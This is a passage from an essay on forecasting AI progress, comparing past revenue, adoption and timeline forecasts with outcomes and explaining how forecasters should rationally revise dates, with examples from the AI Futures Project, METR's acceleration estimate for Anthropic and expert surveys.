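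Forecasts of revenue have been too low. The 421 people in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of that year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI later estimated that revenue had been $6.4 billion at that point. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from a start of $6.4 billion. The low starting figure therefore explains roughly half of the error, in proportional terms, and faster growth than forecast explains the rest.

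Forecasts of AI revenue were too low again in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and they passed $100 billion in July. Even "AI 2027" predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

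Adoption has also slightly exceeded forecasts. Most LEAP panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Public concern was lower than forecast. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. This is weak evidence of their skill, because a forecast of little change is easy to get right over a year or two. People with up to a year of experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2023. That share has since fallen to about 7%, and LEAP's median expert expects it to stay there until 2040.

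Public promises are the strongest evidence that forecasts have been too early about when AI would be used. Hinton's advice about radiologists and the dates that Brin, Ford and Musk gave for driverless cars were all too early. But these are famous failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often such promises fail. Some predictions by named people have also been too pessimistic. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the recent progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Jessica Taylor predicted in 2023 that models would still fail at certain word puzzles that people find easy, and she marks that prediction as wrong in *2025 in AI predictions*.

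The slogan therefore fits promises to replace drivers or doctors better than it fits recorded forecasts of sales and use. But sales and use are not the same as usefulness, and hardly anyone has recorded a forecast comparing the full cost of work done with and without AI, including checking and repair. METR's 2025 trial of experienced programmers is an exception. Both groups of experts predicted that AI would save a lot of time, but METR measured a slowdown. The trial was small and its tools are now old, but the experts had expected AI to be useful for work on which it wasn't yet.

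## How forecasters revise a date

Forecasters who find that AI has progressed faster or slower than they predicted have to decide how far to move their next date. Probability theory provides a standard for these revisions, which can reveal bad ones long before anyone knows when the event will happen.

### What rational revision requires

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by the end of 2030. A result due next month will move her to 70% if it is good and to 40% if it is bad. Her 50% makes sense only if she thinks the good result has a one-in-three chance, because a third of 70% plus two-thirds of 40% is 50%. If she thinks the good result is more likely than that, she should raise her forecast now. Her current forecast should equal the average of her possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She should therefore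 not expect her forecast to go up or down on average.

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this into a test for yes-or-no events. They square each change in a forecaster's probability and add up the squares. If she starts at p and revises rationally until she knows the answer, then

expected total squared movement = p(1 − p)

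The right side measures her initial uncertainty, which peaks at 0.25 when her forecast is 50%. Someone waiting to see whether two coins both land heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If it lands heads, she goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

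Before the answer to a question is known, a forecaster's expected movement (the sum of the squared changes in her probability) should equal the expected fall in her uncertainty. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 70%, back to 30% and then to 70% again has a movement of 0.48 but is no more certain than when she started. If she does this often, she is probably overreacting to news or forgetting what she knew before. Her forecasts on a single question can be enough to detect this. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.07, and 13 swings between 30% and 70% would exceed that.

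Too little movement is evident only across many questions. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 100% in ten equal steps has a total movement of 0.025, a tenth of what the formula predicts. That can be reasonable on a single question. If a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, his chances rise slightly each day he avoids one, and would fall sharply if he made one. But a forecaster who moves slowly towards the right answer on every question is giving too little weight to each piece of news.

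Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and people who revised a lot on one question tended to revise a lot on others.

The test does not work on dates. A probability must stay between 0 and 100%, which limits how far it can rationally swing, but an expected date has no such limits and can move by decades if the forecaster thinks a wide enough range of dates is possible. A median date doesn't have to equal the average of its possible future values. A list of a forecaster's headline dates therefore can't show that she revises badly, though her successive probabilities for one fixed year might.

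### When a receding date is not an error

A forecaster can keep moving a date later without making a mistake, even though such revisions look like a failure to learn and are the subject of the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Suppose a technology has the same chance of arriving every year, about 3.4%, which makes it as likely as not to arrive within 20 years. In 2026, the median date is 2046. If the technology hasn't arrived by 2036, its yearly chance is still 3.4% and the median wait is still 20 years, so the median date is now 2056.

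The average of her possible probabilities a year from now still equals her probability today. If a year passes without the technology, her chance of arrival by 2046 falls from 50% to 48.2%. There is a 96.6% chance of this small drop and a 3.4% chance that the technology will arrive and her probability will jump to 100%. The expected loss and the expected gain are both 1.7 percentage points, so they cancel.

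How far forecasters should push back a date as time passes without useful AI depends on the assumptions behind the forecast. Someone who thinks useful AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 40 years has a median wait of 20 years. After ten years without it, 30 possible years remain, so the median wait is 15 years and the forecast date should be five years later than before. Someone who extends a measured trend to a threshold should expect the wait to shrink as the trend approaches that threshold. If the trend continues as she predicted but her date still slips by a year every year, she must have raised the threshold, and she ought to explain why.

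Errors are easiest to detect across many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 unrelated technologies the same constant yearly chance of arriving, with a median wait of 20 years. If she is right, about six should arrive within ten years, and the chance that none will is about one in a thousand. If none does, she should stop renewing her 20-year forecasts and conclude that her yearly chances were too high.

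### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions in unusual detail. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists two members' median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the dates by which they thought it was as likely as not to exist. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. Eli Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Both forecasters then moved their medians to later dates.

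Newspapers exaggerated a later change in the *AI 2027* forecast. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), 2027 was the mode, or single most likely year. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's writers, explains that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 before publication. The group left the scenario in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. When the group published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared its median dates with the old mode and reported a long delay. Kokotajlo's median had actually moved by about two and a half years.

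| Revision | Milestone | Forecaster | Old median | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to January 2026 | AGI | Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| April 2025 to January 2026 | AGI | Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
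| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Lifland | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 | "Likely" in 2027 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four main reasons for the April revision. They switched to METR's new set of tasks, added three new models, and shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. These reasons overlap. The new tasks and models were also reasons for the shorter doubling time, and Claude Opus 4.6 was both a point on the trend and Kokotajlo's reason for lowering the required horizon. It is legitimate to use one observation twice if it bears on two separate questions, but doing so makes the evidence look broader than it is.

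In August the group introduced its methods based on coding speed-up and revenue, and Lifland and colleagues described the change in dates as slight. They also clarified the question, since only some of them had been allowing for the possibility that governments would slow AI down. All the forecasts now assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible. Dropping an allowance for delay makes a date earlier even without any news about AI, so part of the August revision may come from the new wording. The forecasters remained very uncertain. Lifland put a 10% chance on the date falling by June 2027 and a 90% chance on it falling by October 2070.

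The November revision concerns a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. It exists when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. An Automated Coder has to replace only software engineers. The revision moved Kokotajlo's date for the Superhuman AI Researcher about a year earlier, to 2027, when he had previously expected only the Automated Coder. Putting both milestones in one series would hide this change, because his August date for the Automated Coder was also in 2027.

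### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The biggest reason for the November revision was a METR investigation published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Adding 80% of the 0.9 increase to the old pace of 1 gives about 1.7, the speed-up that the AI Futures Project attributed to AI.

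Both numbers are uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

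Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the investigation or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as more computing power. If computing power is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
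2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

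Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak confirmation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey cited in it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on its assumptions. If the overall pace had risen by a factor of only 1.4, as in METR's estimate for all developers, the second step would need far less extra labour.

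How far METR's findings should have moved a forecaster depends on how much more likely those findings are if the speed-up is at least 1.7 than if it is smaller. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. Someone who started from that figure should have moved to 17% if the findings are five times as likely, and to 68% if they are 50 times as likely. Lifland and colleagues got a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher from the simulations that matched a speed-up of 1.7. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group's own forecast, which it described only as "likely" in 2027, falls between the earliest and latest of these dates.

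Some people who moved their dates in November could have done so sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asks what they had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal progress. His question applies the rule about averages, under which a forecaster who expects a report to show faster progress should bring her dates forward before it appears. She should move them again only if the report differs from what she expected.

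### When groups move

In the best-known revision by a group, the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues contrast this with the previous six years, when the date moved by only one year. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

The change looks smaller when expressed as a probability. In 2022 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points passes through about 33% in 2047, so the group's probability for that year rose by roughly 17 percentage points, to 50%. Because the curve rises slowly, a moderate change in probability moves the median by many years. The date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. Forecasts for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year,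 although 11 of them moved later.

The average forecast can also change between surveys because different people respond. Suppose half of the first group gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2047 and the other half gives it 20%, for an average of 50%. If the optimists make up 60% of the second group, the average rises to 56% even though nobody has changed their mind. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey and drew on six conferences and journals instead of two. Grace and colleagues found that the wider sample had no notable effect on opinion, so most of the change probably came from changed views. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the surveys. But averages from two surveys can't show how many people changed their forecasts, or by how much.

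LEAP's repeated surveys can show how the same people's forecasts change. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

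The average changes were small, but about 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, so many of the individual revisions cancelled out. Because the survey followed the same people, new respondents can't explain the changes, but those who stayed on the panel for nine months may differ from those who left. The scale also measures AI's importance, so the result can't be compared with a 13-year change in a date. LEAP asked for an AGI date in the spring round, and the experts' median was 2050 if AGI arrives this century. A later round is needed to tell whether METR's findings have changed that median.

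### Common errors in revising

People who have already answered a question may anchor on their old answer and adjust it too little. This could explain why LEAP's forecasts moved little on average, but the panellists may also have seen roughly the progress they had expected. The institute could test for anchoring by reminding a random half of the panel of their earlier answers. If the reminded half moved less, anchoring would be part of the reason.

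Averaging an old trend and a new one is another way to revise a forecast too little. Todd blames this for several of his underestimates. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the two trends, and progress then stayed on the faster one. Averaging is reasonable while the evidence is balanced, but it hides that the forecaster expects one of two quite different outcomes. The fast and slow trends compared earlier reach a working-year time horizon in 22 and 43 months, and a forecast of about 33 months matches neither. After seven months the horizon would have grown from 27 hours to about 104 on the fast trend and 54 on the slow one. By then a forecaster should give more weight to one of them, although METR's wide intervals can make even a twofold difference hard to detect.

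Todd made a related mistake with benchmark scores. When scores are low and growing exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had treated the first rise more like one from 10% to 12%.

Forecasters can also overreact to the latest release. Understanding AI suggests that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon did a lot to create an impression of acceleration, because it was twice the estimate for the leading model two months earlier. Suppose a forecaster has seen eight releases that added an average of one doubling each, and the ninth adds two. The average rises from 1 to only 1.11 doublings per release. If releases come every 3.6 months, a threshold that would have been 22 months away had the ninth added only one doubling is now 17 months away, mostly because the starting level is higher. The forecaster should move the date even less if part of the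 jump could be measurement error.

A jump can also have causes that won't recur. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index and might only have caught up. The company might also have made an unusually large increase in the computing power it used for training, which brings progress forward without making later progress faster. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of its four measures in April, using a more reliable method. It fitted several kinds of curve to past results and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting.

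Psychological research suggests that the same person can revise their beliefs too much in some cases and too little in others. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows that people who give too little weight to their earlier beliefs follow the most recent signals. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) finds, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster could therefore overreact to each new model and still underreact to what two years of releases imply. Neither study was about AI dates, but both errors appear in the forecasts of the past two years.

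### Reasons for not moving

Sceptics of the November revisions have several good arguments. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers METR's central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complicated work. The acceleration is also weaker across all developers than at Anthropic. A forecaster who already expected fast progress on tasks with clear answers, and doubted it would carry over to the rest of a researcher's job, has little reason to change her date.

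The blog Second Thoughts objected to the claim that events were moving at 65% of the pace in "AI 2027". That figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The AI 2027 team's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. Part of the shortfall came from the team having since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting date. The team replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which is harder to dismiss as a benchmark effect.

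A third argument is that small differences in acceleration produce very different dates, so noisy data can't justify much confidence in a particular year. Mowshowitz accepts that dates should have moved earlier but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks it would be surprising, though not shocking, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

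These arguments are weaker for a forecaster who expected no acceleration. Even METR's lower estimate of 1.4 would be new information to her, so she should move her date at least a little or explain why she thinks the measurement is wrong. Forecasts of when AI will be useful for a particular job may need much smaller revisions, because faster model development does not by itself change how long checking takes or what insurers require.
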